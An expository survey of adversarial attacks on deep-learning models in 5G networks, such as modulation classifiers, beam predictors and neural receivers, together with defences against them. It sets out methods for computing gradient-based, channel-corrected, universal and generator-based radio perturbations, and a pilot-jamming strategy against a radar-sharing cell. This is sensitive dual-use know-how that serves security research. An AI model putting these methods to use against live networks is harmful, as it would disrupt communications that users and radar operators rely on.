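# Adversarial attacks on deep-learning models in 5G networks, and methods for making the models robust

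## Neural networks in 5G and the ways they can be attacked

An adversarial attack on machine learning in a 5G network is a deliberate change to a radio signal, a measurement or training data that makes a neural network give a wrong output. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers fit to example data instead of deriving from theory. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such functions. Equipment makers and researchers want to use neural networks in 5G because some radio problems are hard to describe with a formula, such as how a signal scatters around a city square, and others take too long to solve exactly, such as how best to share capacity among many users.

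Deep learning brought a known weakness into 5G. *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens* (Usama, Mitra et al., 2020) cites a 2013 report by Szegedy and colleagues that small changes to a deep network's input can disrupt its output. Image researchers soon had a standard demonstration, in which a faint, computed pattern makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh et al., 2020) applies the example to radio, where a small added disturbance makes a classifier mistake one modulation (a way of turning bits into wave shapes) for another.

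### The parts of a 5G network

A phone or any other device that connects to a 5G network is called user equipment (UE). It exchanges radio signals with a base station, the gNodeB. Operators can split the gNodeB's processing between a distributed unit near the antennas and a centralised unit further away. The gNodeBs together form the radio access network. They connect to the core network, which holds the subscriber databases and runs the functions that manage the whole network. Operators can also divide the shared equipment into network slices, which are logical networks with separate guarantees, so that a factory's robots do not have to compete with a stadium's video streams.

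O-RAN is an architecture with open interfaces between radio parts from different vendors. It adds software called the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), which oversees many gNodeBs. Third parties can write applications for the RIC, and those that act within about a second are called xApps.

A 5G gNodeB often has dozens of antennas and serves several users at once on the same frequencies, which is called massive MIMO. It adjusts the timing of the signal at each antenna to concentrate energy in one direction, forming a beam. To aim the beam well, it needs channel state information (CSI), a description of how the radio path changes a signal between transmitter and receiver. CSI is measured using pilots, signals whose content the receiver knows beforehand. The receiver compares the pilot that arrived with the one that was sent to work out the effect of the path. Pilots take up airtime, and more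 antennas require more pilots. Lin (2025), in *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations*, notes that the standard now supports 128 antenna ports and that pilot overhead under the older design rises in proportion to the number of ports. Much of the case for neural networks in 5G radio is that they can predict part of the CSI, so that less of it has to be measured with pilots.

### One phone, from first contact to data

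Before a phone transmits in a shared band, the network may have to find out what else is using the frequency. A classifier can do this by taking raw radio samples as input and outputting a label, such as "radar" or "empty". A related model takes a device's first transmission as input and identifies the hardware from small imperfections in the waveform.

The phone then measures the beams as the gNodeB sends them in turn. It picks a strong one and replies with a short preamble, the first message of random access. Testing every beam is slow, so a beam-prediction model takes the measured strength of a few beams and predicts the best one from a larger set. Another version uses past measurements to predict which beam will be best a moment later.

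At this point the gNodeB still has no current information about the channel. According to Lin, it therefore starts with conservative modulation and without precise beamforming, and throughput dips until the first CSI arrives. The phone measures the pilots and reports back, and neural networks can help with this in two ways. A prediction model on the phone estimates the channel a few milliseconds ahead from recent measurements, because a report is already out of date when the gNodeB uses it. A compression model consists of an encoder on the phone, which turns the measured channel into a short string of bits, and a decoder at the gNodeB, which rebuilds the channel from that string.

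The gNodeB uses CSI to decide how much power to give each user and how densely to pack each user's bits. The second decision is called link adaptation. A neural network can make it by choosing a modulation and a level of error-correction coding based on recent radio conditions. Ericsson's *When AI has no time to think* gives a time limit of a few tens of microseconds for all the scheduled phones in all the cells that one processing unit serves, so the model has to be small. For power allocation, researchers train neural networks to map users' positions or channel strengths to a transmit power for each user.

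Now data flows. Zheng, Jiang and Dai (2026), in *FM-Receiver*, set out the conventional receiver for the uplink, phone to gNodeB. At each point of a grid of times and frequencies the antennas receive

y = Hx + n,

where x holds the symbols the phones sent, H is the channel and n is noise. The receiver first estimates H at the pilot positions, in effect dividing the received value by the known pilot, and interpolates to the positions in between. Next comes equalisation, which uses the estimate to undo the channel and recover an approximate x. A demapper then converts each symbol into one number per bit, the logarithm of the odds that the bit is 0 and not 1. From those numbers an error-correcting decoder recovers the message. A neural receiver takes the whole received grid and outputs the log-odds directly, so it replaces the first three steps and usually leaves the decoder alone. Zheng and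 colleagues' own design replaces the decoder too.

The network may also use a positioning model to locate the phone. The model takes the pattern of echoes in the channel and outputs coordinates, or an intermediate quantity such as the probability of a clear line of sight. Models further from the antenna, in the RIC and the core, take counters and reports from many cells and output decisions about handovers, slices and traffic.

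| Task | Input | Output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying signals and devices | Radio samples | Type of signal, or identity of device | Research |
| Beam prediction | Strength of some beams, now or earlier | Best beam, now or later | Specified in Release 19 |
| CSI prediction | Phone's past channel measurements | Future channel | Specified in Release 19, on the phone only |
| CSI compression | Measured channel | Short code, then rebuilt channel | Studied in Releases 18 and 19; planned for Release 20 |
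| Positioning | Echo pattern of the channel | Location or line-of-sight probability | Specified in Release 19 |
| Link adaptation | Recent radio conditions | Modulation and coding | On sale; in live networks and trials |
| Power allocation | User positions or channel strengths | Power per user | Research |
| Neural receiver | Received grid | Log-odds of each bit | Research and prototypes |
| Network control | Counters and reports | Handover, slice and traffic decisions | Interfaces specified; models left to vendors |

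### What the standard covers and what operators run

3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, publishes them in numbered releases. Release 18 studied three uses of machine learning on the radio link: CSI feedback, beam management and positioning. Release 19 turned part of that study into binding specification, and the adopted text, *38.300 v19.3.0*, names beam management, CSI prediction and positioning. According to 3GPP's *Highlights Issue 11* (2025), Release 19's features were completed in September 2025 and its stable protocols in December, so manufacturers have had about a year to implement them in phones and base stations. 3GPP specified the signalling around a model, including how a phone declares which functions it supports, how it collects data, and how the network switches a function on or off. It left the model itself to the vendor, and Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point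 out in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* that 3GPP has not even recommended a baseline.

Release 19 did not include CSI compression because the phone maker's encoder has to match the network vendor's decoder, and it was unclear whether the benefit would justify that effort. *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025) collects results that ten sources submitted to 3GPP, which show improvements in reconstruction accuracy of 1.4 to 21.4 percent over the conventional codebook. Release 20 takes up the feature again, and its detailed specifications are scheduled to freeze in March 2027 (3GPP, 2026).

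Commercial use has instead involved features such as link adaptation, which happens inside the gNodeB, so a vendor can change it without waiting for new phones. Ericsson (2026) announced in May that its neural version had entered large-scale commercial trials on T-Mobile's live traffic, with gains of up to 15 percent. Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* reports that Orange Spain tested the same feature on its live network in Madrid in July. Tomás (2026), in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*, reports that about 15 Ericsson customers had live deployments or trials by September, but does not say how many had each. ICT Business' *Ericsson Unveils AI Software in RAN Subscription* lists link adaptation and beamforming among the first features operators can buy. Daws (2026), in *O2 and Nokia deploy AI-RAN on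 live 5G network*, reports that in October O2 ran one of Nokia's learned radio features on a commercial site at London Paddington while customers used it. The performance figures come from vendors and operators and cover speed and coverage, not behaviour under attack.

Researchers mostly attack models that are not in service. Usama and colleagues attacked a modulation classifier and two experimental end-to-end radio systems, none of which performs link adaptation. They chose these targets partly because open models and datasets existed for them.

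### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model while the model is in use. Usama and colleagues give the standard formulation: for a classifier f and an input x, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. The input x + δ is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack comes earlier, corrupting the data or updates the model learns from. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that is hard to notice because the model works normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular waveform that the attacker can send later.

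Most attackers in the 5G literature want the model to produce a wrong output, either any error or a specific one, such as a beam that points away from the user. Others try to copy the model by collecting pairs of its inputs and outputs and training an imitation on them, which is called a model-copying or extraction attack. A third group tries to learn about the training data. A membership-inference attack uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given device or record was among the training examples, which could reveal that a certain phone had been in a certain place.

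Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, and a black-box attacker has no access to the parameters. White-box tests are useful even though they may look unrealistic, because they bound the damage and secrecy is an unreliable defence. For example, 3GPP has considered a fully specified reference model for CSI compression, which would put the model's parameters in a public document.

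A black-box attacker can often prepare the disturbance on a surrogate model, a copy or imitation of the target, because an input that fools one network frequently fools another with similar training data. Usama and colleagues tested this on a radio link whose transmitter and receiver were both neural networks that kept learning from feedback. They ran it for 600 rounds and, between rounds 200 and 400, added disturbances prepared on a different model. Receiver accuracy fell from 95 percent to nearly 80 and recovered once the attack stopped. The result probably overstates what an outside attacker could achieve, because the surrogate shared the target's basic architecture, which an outsider would have to guess.

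Radio makes attacks harder in other ways. Someone attacking an online image service can submit pictures and read the answers. Adesina and colleagues stress that a radio attacker can neither write directly to the model's input nor query it, and must instead infer the model's decisions from how the network behaves. The disturbance also has to cross the air, which weakens it and shifts its phase. The attacker therefore needs some idea of the channel to the victim and of the signal the victim will be receiving, as well as knowledge of the model.

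### Why encryption does not protect a measurement

5G encrypts user data, and it encrypts and authenticates most control messages once a connection is secure. It does so in a software layer well above the antennas, on bits. Encryption hides what the bits say, and authentication lets the receiver check that nobody altered them on the way. A beam predictor or a neural receiver takes its input before any of that applies. If an attacker transmits a disturbance z, which reaches the antennas through its own channel G, the receiver measures

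y = Hx + Gz + n.

The antennas add the terms together, and no key can separate them. Pilots offer little help, because the receiver must know them in advance and an attacker can often work them out from the published standard.

In Release 19, a model in the network gets its input from the phone's channel measurements and reports. If an attacker disturbs the pilot signal that the phone measures, the phone will report a wrong value. Even perfect encryption would not prevent this, because the error occurs before the report is encrypted.

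Training data has the same gap. 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) lets the gNodeB instruct phones to log radio measurements and upload them for training. These uploads travel in cryptographically protected control messages, so an outsider cannot rewrite them in transit but can disturb the signal while the phone is measuring it. An insider's attack is easier, since a phone with a valid subscription and altered software could upload invented values and still pass every authentication check. Authentication establishes who sent a message but does not check whether its contents are true.

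Cryptography helps against attacks that depend on tampering with files or messages, such as a model being sent to a phone or an entry in a controller's database.

### Kinds of defence

Usama and colleagues sort defences into those that modify the data, those that add a second model and those that modify the model itself. The main ones are these:

- Adversarial training trains the model on attacked inputs, generated anew as it learns.
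- Defensive distillation trains a second model on the softened outputs of a first, so that small input changes move its output less.
- Input cleaning filters or reconstructs the input before the model receives it.
- Detection looks for signs of an attack and rejects or flags the suspect input.
- A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no disturbance below a stated size can change the output.
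- Robust aggregation limits the influence of any one participant in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send in updates instead of raw data.

Gradient masking can make a defence look better than it is. The slope that an attacker follows to find a harmful input becomes uninformative, so standard attacks fail although harmful inputs still exist. The usual way to check for this is with an adaptive attack, which is redesigned using knowledge of the defence. Usama and colleagues ask for one in any evaluation of a 5G model.

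Release 19 also lets the network monitor a model's performance and fall back to the conventional algorithm. 3GPP did not design this safeguard against attackers, but models can also fail without an attack. Gao and colleagues found that CSI models lost much of their accuracy when moved, without retraining, from one channel simulator to another. Fallback would presumably also limit the harm from a crude, lasting attack. However, the monitor uses measurements from the same radio link, so a disturbance that corrupts the model's input may also corrupt the check.

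## How a small disturbance is computed and sent over the air

An attacker who wants a trained model to fail has to work out what to add to its input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

Here x is the clean input, y the correct output, θ the model's parameters and δ the disturbance. L is the loss, the measure of error that engineers minimise in training. The attacker can choose only δ, from a set S of disturbances small enough to transmit with the available power or to hide. (Adversarial training places this problem inside a second one, in which engineers choose θ to keep the worst loss low.) Image researchers usually limit the change to each pixel, while radio researchers usually limit the disturbance's total power, ‖δ‖² ≤ P, where ‖δ‖² is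 the sum of the squares of the values in δ. An attacker who wants one particular wrong output t minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) instead.

### From a gradient to a disturbance

Finding the exact maximum is generally out of reach for a deep network. Over a short distance, though, the loss behaves almost like a straight slope:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + s·δ.

The list s is the gradient, which holds the slope of the loss with respect to each input value, and s·δ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Among all disturbances of power P, this sum is largest when δ points the same way as s, so the best choice is

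δ = √P · s / ‖s‖.

This is the fast gradient method. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived the original version, which limits the change in each input value to ε. Under that limit, the best change to each value is ε times the sign of its slope. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives the power-limited form above. Either version needs only one gradient, which ordinary training software can compute.

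The straight-line approximation gets worse as δ grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

δ ← Π(δ + α · s(x + δ) / ‖s(x + δ)‖).

Here α is the step size, and Π scales δ back to power P whenever a step exceeds the limit. Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel and used the sign of the gradient in each step. They ran the method from 100,000 random starting points on each of several small images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture applies only when the gradient is informative, so it does not cover models with gradient masking.

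Taking more steps can backfire when the attacker works on a surrogate, because the disturbance may fit quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share. Dong and colleagues reduced this problem with momentum, a running total m of past gradients:

m ← μm + s(x + δ) / ‖s(x + δ)‖₁

δ ← δ + α · m / ‖m‖

The factor μ sets how much carries over from earlier steps, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and α is √P divided by the number of steps. They computed disturbances on one image classifier, Inception v3, using the version of the method that limits the change to each pixel. They then tried the same disturbances on other classifiers. The table gives the share of images that each classifier got wrong.

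| Method | Inception v3 (used to compute the attack) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Repeated steps | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

The iterative method beat the one-step method on the first model but lost to it on the other two, so success on a surrogate is a poor guide to success on the target.

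### Why noise of equal power is the baseline

Enough random noise will make any receiver fail, so measuring what an attacker gains by computing a disturbance requires comparing that disturbance with random noise of the same power.

Suppose a model computes a score w·x from 1,000 real input values, where every weight in w is +1 or −1 and every input value has size 1. The model's answer changes once the score moves by 10. An attacker changes each input value by 0.01 and gives each change the same sign as the corresponding weight. Each change then raises the score by 0.01, so the score rises by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

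Random noise with the same typical size of 0.01 per value has random signs, so most of its changes cancel. Its typical (root-mean-square) shift is only √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.32, which is 31.6 times smaller than the attack's shift of 10. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the noise would need 1,000 times as much power to produce a typical shift of 10. Each factor of ten in power is 10 decibels (dB), so the attacker has a 30 dB advantage.

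For n real-valued inputs, the advantage is 10 log₁₀ n dB, so it grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain why models with many inputs are vulnerable even when they are nearly linear. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is only a rough guide.

The usual measure of an attack's strength is the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR):

PSR = 10 log₁₀ (power of the disturbance / power of the legitimate signal).

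In the example, the attacker succeeds at a PSR of −40 dB, while random noise needs about −10 dB to cause the same typical shift. A Gaussian jammer, which transmits random noise, requires no knowledge of the model and also harms conventional receivers. An attack's damage therefore reflects a weakness in the neural network only to the extent that it exceeds the damage a jammer causes at equal power.

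*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on classifiers that tell ten radio transmitters apart by their hardware imperfections. The transmitters used LoRa, a low-power standard for sensors, not 5G. At a PSR of −54 dB, about four millionths of the signal's power, a convolutional network misidentified 87.2 percent of packets under the one-step sign method and 96.2 percent under PGD. Gaussian noise of the same power had hardly any effect.

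The PSR of −54 dB compares powers inside the software, because Ma and colleagues added the disturbance directly to the classifier's input, a processed picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time. An attacker could not work out a transmit power from this ratio. In general, a PSR means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers measured it at the attacker's antenna, the receiver's antenna or the model's input.

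### What changes when the attacker has to transmit

A radio attacker cannot query the target model, so it has to guess the labels it uses to train a surrogate. Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security*, point out that the surrogate's inputs also differ from the target's, because the attacker's antenna is in a different place and records a different version of the same signal. The attacker's hardware may also process that signal differently.

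The disturbance also arrives through the attacker's own channel G, so that the receiver measures y = Hx + Gδ + n. The effect of G follows from the linear approximation. In the simplest case G multiplies each value of the disturbance by a complex number G_k, which changes its strength and turns its phase. The change in the loss is then roughly the sum of the terms

|s_k| · |G_k| · |δ_k| · cos φ_k,

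where φ_k is the angle between the disturbance as it arrives and the most harmful direction. If the attacker ignores the channel and every value turns by the same angle, the attack keeps its full effect at 0° and loses it at 90°. At 180° it makes the correct answer more likely. If the angles vary independently from value to value, the terms mostly cancel, and the attacker is back to the performance of random noise.

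Timing errors have a similar effect. 5G spreads data over many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers, and a small delay shifts the phase by an amount that grows steadily from one subcarrier to the next. On a carrier 100 MHz wide, a delay of 10 nanoseconds, in which a radio wave travels about three metres, makes the phase shift vary by a full cycle from one edge to the other. *SATversary* (2025), which studies attacks on the identification of satellite transmitters, assumes that an attacker can transmit at roughly the right moment but cannot match symbols or phase perfectly, because that usually requires feedback from the victim's receiver.

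Researchers differ in how much of the over-the-air transmission they model. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026) gives each attacker a separate channel that weakens with distance. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) instead adds the disturbance directly at the receiver's antennas, with perfect synchronisation. It states that its results show a vulnerability of the model, not a feasible over-the-air attack. Such tests are still useful to designers as a worst case.

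### Computing the attack through the channel

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues gave the first detailed treatment of the attacker's channel in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020). They simulated attacks on a small convolutional network that identifies a signal's modulation from 128 complex samples. They used a public dataset of 220,000 signals with eleven modulations. The simulated attacker's channel included fading, signal loss with distance and shadowing by obstacles.

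They began with an attacker who knows the model, the received signal and the channel G, and compared three ways of correcting a disturbance d that would work best if there were no channel:

- Channel inversion sends d_k / G_k, so that the disturbance arrives with exactly the intended shape. It spends most of its power on the values where the channel is weakest.
- The maximum-received-power design sends G_k* d_k, where G_k* has the same size as G_k and the opposite phase. Each value arrives as |G_k|² d_k, with the right phase and with most of the power where the channel is strong.
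- The minimum-mean-squared-error design sends a multiple of G_k* d_k / (|G_k|² + λ). A small λ brings it close to inversion, and a large λ close to the maximum-received-power design.

When d is the gradient, the maximum-received-power design is the fast gradient method applied with a limit on transmitted power. This is because, if the loss changes by s·(Gδ), the best δ under that limit points along G*s.

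With a signal 10 dB above the noise, the attack that ignored the channel barely reduced accuracy when the disturbance was weak. Channel inversion was less effective than the maximum-received-power design. The strongest attack over most of the power range combined that design with the looser goal of causing any error. Kim and colleagues explain that an attacker with a specific goal has only ten wrong labels to aim for, while one who accepts any error can move the signal in whatever direction works best.

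They reported the disturbance's strength as its ratio to the noise instead of as PSR. Their signal was 10 dB above the noise, so a disturbance as strong as the noise has a PSR of −10 dB if all the powers are measured at the same point. Their limit P applied to what the attacker transmitted.

A disturbance computed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. To fool both with one transmission, the attacker added the two channel-corrected gradients before choosing a direction. This worked better than computing two separate disturbances and mixing them. To attack a system that combines the decisions of several sensors, the attacker therefore needs to know every channel involved.

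An outside attacker would find it hard to learn the channel to the victim. If the victim transmits on the frequency it listens on, the attacker can estimate the channel from those transmissions, but it cannot do this if the victim only listens. Kim and colleagues also assumed that the disturbance arrived synchronized with the signal.

### Attacks that do not need to know the signal

A universal perturbation is one fixed disturbance that causes errors on many inputs. The attacker computes it in advance and sends it without knowing what the victim is receiving. A disturbance tailored to one signal is of little use if the signal has passed before the attacker finishes the calculation.

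Kim and colleagues built a single disturbance by collecting example signals, computing the best disturbance for each, and extracting the direction these disturbances had most in common. For the last step, they tried both principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and rebuilds it. The same approach works when the attacker does not know the channel. The attacker draws many random channels from a statistical model, computes a disturbance for each, and again keeps the common part.

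In these experiments, knowing the exact channel helped an attacker more than knowing the exact signal. An attacker with 40 example signals and the exact channel did better than one who knew the exact signal but only the channel's statistics. At high power, the universal attack built from those 40 examples even beat channel inversion with full knowledge of the signal.

Ma and colleagues instead built a universal disturbance by going through example signals one at a time. Whenever the current disturbance failed to change a signal's label, they added the smallest step that would push that signal over the nearest decision boundary, and they scaled the total back whenever it exceeded the limit. At −40 dB, the universal disturbance fooled two recurrent networks (models that process a signal step by step) on about 80 percent and 60 percent of packets, while attacks tailored to each packet fooled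 both almost every time. The universal disturbance's success rate also levelled off at 90 percent however much power they added, because a strong universal disturbance makes the network attribute every packet to the same device, and with ten devices, a tenth of the packets really do come from it.

Both groups then assumed that the attacker did not know the target model and computed the disturbance on a surrogate model instead. In the LoRa experiments, disturbances computed on one recurrent network had a success rate of 87 to 90 percent against a different recurrent network. Between two convolutional networks that differed by two layers, the rate was only 52 to 57 percent. Ma and colleagues still reported 81.7 percent against a convolutional network when they used a different surrogate model, different devices of the same kind and recordings made months apart in the same test.

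Kim and colleagues found weaker transfer. An attack computed on a surrogate with the same architecture as the target but different training data worked about as well as one with limited knowledge of the channel. When the surrogate had one extra hidden layer, the attack at high power was only about as effective as one that ignored the channel.

The difference between the two studies may come partly from the channel, since Ma and colleagues added their disturbances in software. The signals an attacker collects for training also pass through a different channel from those the target receives. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) points out that earlier work commonly assumed that the surrogate and target models receive inputs with the same statistics, which may not be true when their antennas are in different places. Adesina and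 colleagues add that an attack prepared on a model that uses time-domain signals does not necessarily work on one that uses frequency-domain signals.

### Generators that produce many disturbances

A defender can estimate a single universal disturbance and subtract it. The receiver knows its pilots, so it can remove them from the received signal and average the remainder over many repetitions to recover the disturbance. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) did this with 10,000 pilots, and subtracting the estimate removed the attack.

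They then designed an attack to survive the defence. They trained a generator, a neural network that turns a random number z into a disturbance G(z), so that the attacker can send a different disturbance each time. (G here is the generator, not the channel above.) Training maximises the target's average loss over many signals and values of z, with a limit on the disturbance's power. At every training step they also rotated the disturbance by a random phase, so that the generator would learn disturbances that work without phase synchronisation.

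The generator's training included two further terms. One rewarded it for making successive disturbances different from each other, because the first version's were so similar that averaging over pilots still worked. The other made the disturbances resemble natural noise, using a second network trained to distinguish them from Gaussian noise. That network's F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.99 to about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing, and the attack lost only a little strength.

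They tested three targets: a modulation classifier, a neural network that estimates the channel and detects data on 64 subcarriers, and an autoencoder link, in which the transmitter and receiver are neural networks trained together. The PSR compared powers at the receiver. Without any defence, the generator did little better than a single fixed disturbance, and on the modulation classifier it had no advantage. With defences in place the two came apart:

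| Target and defence | Single fixed disturbance | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation classifier, estimated disturbance subtracted | Accuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 | Accuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.23 |
| Data detector on 64 subcarriers, defended | Negligible effect | Nine times as many bit errors |
| Autoencoder link, adversarial training, PSR −6 dB | Mostly ineffective | Block errors up by four orders of magnitude |

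The disturbance in the last result is strong. At −6 dB it has a quarter of the signal's power, and plain noise at that level would also cause errors. The attack may have needed so much power partly because the autoencoder's receiver takes in only 14 real numbers per message. For 14 numbers, the linear formula gives an advantage over noise of about 11 dB, compared with 24 dB for the 256 numbers that the other two models take in.

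A defender who knew the generator's exact parameters could cancel the attack completely, although Bahramali and colleagues consider such knowledge unlikely. When the defender knew only the generator's structure, training a copy and subtracting the copy's output made the errors worse. The attack was slightly weaker on all three targets when the attacker had to use a surrogate for the target model.

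Later work has used generators to deal with unknown timing. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one above, presents an attack on models that recognise people's movements from Wi-Fi channel measurements. The attack system, GRAW, runs on the router and disturbs the known preamble that devices use to measure the channel, much as phones use pilots in 5G. It first computes disturbances by applying the fast gradient method to a surrogate model over complete recordings. A generator then learns to imitate those disturbances using only the most recent channel measurements, so it does not need to know when the target's recording window begins or how often the target takes samples.

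In a live test with software-defined radios, GRAW succeeded more than half the time at a PSR of −4 dB, while 99.7 percent of data packets still arrived. At that ratio, the disturbance has about 40 percent of the preamble's power, far more than in software-only tests. The attacker is also the legitimate transmitter, so the disturbance leaves the same antennas as the signal and arrives in sync with it. An outsider attacking a 5G phone would have neither advantage.

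## Attacks on models that identify signals: spectrum sharing, modulation and device authentication

Work on adversarial radio signals began with classifiers, partly because a label is easy to mark as right or wrong and because modulation classification already had a public dataset and open code. How much an error matters depends on what the network uses the label for.

### Modulation classifiers

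*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) presents an attack on a modulation classifier that searches for the weakest disturbance that changes the label of a given signal. For each possible label, the attack computes the gradient direction that moves the classifier towards that label, then uses a bisection search to find the smallest step in that direction that causes an error. It keeps the direction that needs the least power. Kim and colleagues later used the same classifier and public dataset to study the attacker's channel.

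Sadeghi and Larsson also compared the disturbance with the receiver's noise. In decibels, this perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is

PNR = PSR + SNR,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. At a PNR of about 0 dB, where the disturbance is as strong as the noise, the attack could make the classifier mislabel every signal, at all three signal-to-noise ratios they plotted. Disturbances ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy significantly.

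The attacker in this test knew the model and the exact signal, and could align the perturbation with it sample by sample. Sadeghi and Larsson then removed these advantages. They built a universal perturbation using principal component analysis, which Kim and colleagues later adopted. Computing it from 50 examples took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method from image research. At a PSR of −10 dB, it cut the classifier's accuracy by half and did far more damage than Gaussian noise of the same power. They also computed the perturbation on a surrogate model with a quite different, fully connected design and shifted it in time by a random amount. It still worked nearly as well as the white-box version.

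That last result suggests that an attacker needs neither the model nor precise timing. But Sadeghi and Larsson added the disturbance directly to the classifier's input, so it was not subject to the channel effects that made weak, uncorrected disturbances almost harmless in Kim and colleagues' simulations.

Usama and colleagues used the same dataset for the first of three 5G case studies. They dropped the three analogue modulations because mobile networks have been digital since the second generation. Their white-box attack used the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches iteratively for the smallest disturbance that produces an error. Accuracy fell distinctly, but they plotted it against the signal-to-noise ratio rather than the disturbance's power. The result therefore confirms that harmful inputs exist but does not compare the attack with a jammer of equal power.

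The second case study was an autoencoder link, an example of unsupervised learning because the transmitter and receiver train together without labelled data. The attacker started with random noise and adjusted it to maximise the activations inside the receiver's network when no signal was present. This method needs no recordings of real transmissions. The resulting noise often caused more block errors than a conventional jammer.

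In the third study, on reinforcement learning, Usama and colleagues used 200 of these disturbances to attack the link that keeps learning from feedback. Its accuracy dropped during the attack and then recovered, which they credit to the system's ability to adapt. But the recovery came after the attack had ended, when a receiver that had learned nothing would also have recovered. Showing adaptation would require an improvement during the attack.

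A 5G link may not need a modulation classifier, since the gNodeB tells each phone which modulation to expect. The main users are spectrum monitors and eavesdroppers, who get no such message. The "attacker" can therefore be a legitimate sender hiding its modulation from a hostile listener. Such a sender must also keep its message readable to its intended receiver. For this reason, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, proposed bit error rate as the main measure, in place of the test used in image research, which is whether a person would notice the change. They found that modulation classifiers remain vulnerable over the air, but that effects inside the receiver can weaken an attack considerably.

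*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which a sender disguises its own signal, tested with software-defined radios. The sender adds a disturbance prepared in advance for each modulation, which works regardless of the data and timing, and the attack was effective across a physical channel. Like the router in the Wi-Fi attack, this sender has advantages that an outsider lacks, so the result is weak evidence that an outsider could do the same to a 5G receiver.

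Universal perturbations are still a common test. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against white-box versions in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*. The defended network was significantly more accurate than an undefended one.

### A 5G cell that shares its band with radar

Signal classification has a clearer role where 5G shares spectrum. In the United States, commercial networks may use the Citizens Broadband Radio Service band, from 3,550 to 3,700 MHz, as long as they give priority to radar. Sensors monitor the band for radar and report to a central system, which signals to the gNodeB whether it may transmit. Sagduyu and colleagues simulated such an arrangement with a neural network as the radar detector.

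The detector takes 200 readings of received power and outputs "idle" or "busy". It has two hidden layers of 512 units each. The researchers trained it on 500 samples and tested it on another 500, with the radar 1,000 metres from the gNodeB. Without an attack, it identified every idle period correctly, so the 5G system used all of the free airtime. It missed 5.6 percent of the busy periods, leaving those radar transmissions unprotected.

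The attacker, 1,010 metres from the radar, takes its own power readings and cannot observe the detector's output. But a phone sends an acknowledgement when it receives data successfully, and the attacker can sense whether one is sent. It uses "acknowledged" and "not acknowledged" as labels to train a surrogate with almost the same design as the detector. The detector determines whether the channel is free, while the surrogate predicts whether a transmission will succeed, which is what the attacker needs to know to disrupt transmissions.

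The surrogate predicted every acknowledgement correctly and wrongly predicted one in 4.8 percent of the cases without one. As a result, only 4.48 percent of the attacker's jamming transmissions fell in slots with no successful transmission to disrupt.

The attacker can then jam the data or transmit during a much shorter period beforehand. Sagduyu and colleagues describe this period in the attack's design as the sensing period, when added power makes an idle channel look busy, but in the results as the gNodeB's pilot signal. In their example, the data lasts nine times as long as the pilot, and the attacker has enough energy to jam the data in 20 percent of slots. Using that energy on the data cuts throughput by 19.08 percent, while using it on the pilots cuts throughput by 100 percent.

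If jamming one pilot takes one unit of energy, jamming one slot's data takes nine, so the attacker's energy budget averages 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units per slot, which is more than the one unit per slot needed to jam every pilot. The 100 percent figure also holds only if a slot with a jammed pilot carries no data.

With an energy budget of 1.8 units, though, the attacker does not need a surrogate, because it could jam every pilot blindly and have energy left over. Predicting acknowledgements saves energy and makes the attack harder to notice, since the attacker stays silent when there is nothing to disrupt, but it does not cause the drop in throughput to zero.

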